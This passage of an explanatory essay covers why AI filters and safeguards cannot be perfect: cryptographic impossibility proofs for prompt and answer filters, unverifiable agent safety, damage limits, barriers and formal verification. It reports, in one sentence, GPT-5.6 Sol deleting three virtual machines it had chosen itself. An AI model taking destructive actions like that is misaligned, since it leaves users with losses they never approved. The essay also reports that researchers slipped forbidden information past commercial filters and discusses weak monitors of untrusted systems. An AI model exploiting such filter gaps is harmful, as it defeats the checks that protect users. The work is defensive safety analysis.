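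The cryptographic result has a more direct connection to filters. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that screens prompts for a language model. Their theorem assumes that

- the filter runs significantly faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's internals while in use;
- innocent prompts are varied, and the filter must accept nearly all of them;
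- some mathematical problems cannot be solved without a certain amount of computing time, which is a common assumption in cryptography.

Under these conditions, there are models with harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones.

Quanta Magazine covered this work in December 2025 in an article titled *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*. "Always" overstates the theorem, which proves only that such models exist. It does not show that any particular commercial model is one of them, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way.

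They defend such results by pointing to a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw that had once looked contrived. Quanta Magazine reports that another team, inspired by their work, got forbidden information past the filters on Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok without using any real cryptography. This experimental finding supports the general warning about weak filters, but it only covers particular products at a particular time.

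Ball and colleagues also prove a result about filters that screen answers. It holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but only where judging the harm in an answer is very hard. If harm is easy to recognise, as with a leaked password, they agree that a filter is easy to build. Their results do not rule out safeguards that use the model's internal activity, such as the latest constitutional classifiers.

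These proofs address whether a failing input exists, not how often people would send one in ordinary use or how hard it would be to find one for a real model. Harmful prompts are easy to produce in the cryptographers' example, but the cryptographers designed that model to allow them. Developers who accept both results therefore still have good reason to measure failure rates and make attacks harder.

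*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) examines a different safeguard, one that decides whether an agent may run a program. It proves that if the danger depends on what a program does, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and only dangerous ones. No finite list of banned programs can block them all either. A safeguard can still block every dangerous program if it is allowed to block harmless ones too. For example, it could allow only ten programs that people have already checked, but the agent would then be much less useful.

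### Limiting the damage instead

Suppose a company lets an agent buy supplies with a payment card limited to $500 a day. Whether the agent misreads an order, falls for a fraud, or fails in some way that nobody has imagined, the company can lose at most $500 a day through that card. Limits on access are attractive for unanticipated failures because they do not require anyone to list the possible failures, recognise them or estimate their probabilities.

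The same approach protects information. An agent that never receives customers' passwords can't reveal them, whatever an attacker types. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) argues that developers should make forbidden data flows impossible by design, because filters that interpret language can only make them less likely. It argues this to support its own security system, but the distinction is useful.

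Developers can also make actions reversible. If a company keeps deleted files for 30 days, an agent that deletes the wrong ones causes only an inconvenience, provided someone notices in time. When GPT-5.6 Sol deleted three virtual machines that it had chosen itself, the mistake would have mattered less if the user could have restored them.

This approach doesn't work for some harms. Nobody can take back a secret once it is public, or make a reader forget how to produce a poison. A chat assistant with no tools can still give dangerous advice, because the product requires it to communicate with users. Limits also have to apply to all agents combined, because a thousand agents with separate $500 cards could spend $500,000 in a day if they all made the same mistake.

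The bound also depends on the barrier. If an agent can cause outside harm only by getting past a barrier, the chance of harm is no higher than the chance that the barrier fails, however badly the agent behaves inside. But barriers can fail, as one did before the attack on Hugging Face. A barrier's past reliability is weak evidence that it will hold against an agent that actively looks for ways around it, as an adaptive adversary would. Simple barriers are easier to trust because it is easier to check that a computer has no network connection than that a complicated filter blocks every forbidden connection.

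### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a three-part approach to limiting harm through formal proof. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

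For example, an AI might control an insulin pump. The world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, including the uncertainty. The specification might require that blood sugar stays above a dangerous level. The pump would give a dose only with a proof that the dose meets this requirement. Because the proof concerns the outcome, it would not matter why the AI had proposed a bad dose or whether anyone had seen that mistake before, which is an advantage over a list of known failures.

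The difficulty is that the proof can only be as good as the world model and the specification. Suppose that the proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if the world model is correct, and engineers are 99% sure that it is. Without further information about what happens if it is wrong, they can conclude only that the chance of harm is at most

0.000001 + 0.01,

or about 1%. Almost all of this comes from doubt about the world model, and a better proof would not reduce it. A specification can also leave something out. A pump that never lets blood sugar fall too low might let it rise too high.

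Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the most serious threats from AI involve parts of the physical world that nobody can model precisely enough for formal proofs of safety. His objection is strongest for systems that deal broadly with biology or human behaviour, and weaker for a narrow device whose surroundings engineers understand well.

Ball and colleagues also object to a related proposal by Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Bengio and colleagues suggested using an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals to guard a more powerful AI that acts. Ball and colleagues reply that a guard weaker than the system it oversees will miss some harmful prompts, and they ask why anyone would still need the untrusted system if the guard were equally capable.

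This objection matters less if the untrusted system has to supply a proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a fairly simple program can check the work of a far more capable system. The program can reject any action without a valid proof, although this may rule out many useful actions. For a general-purpose assistant, it would probably rule out nearly all of them, because nobody has a mathematical model of what hundreds of millions of people will do with its answers.
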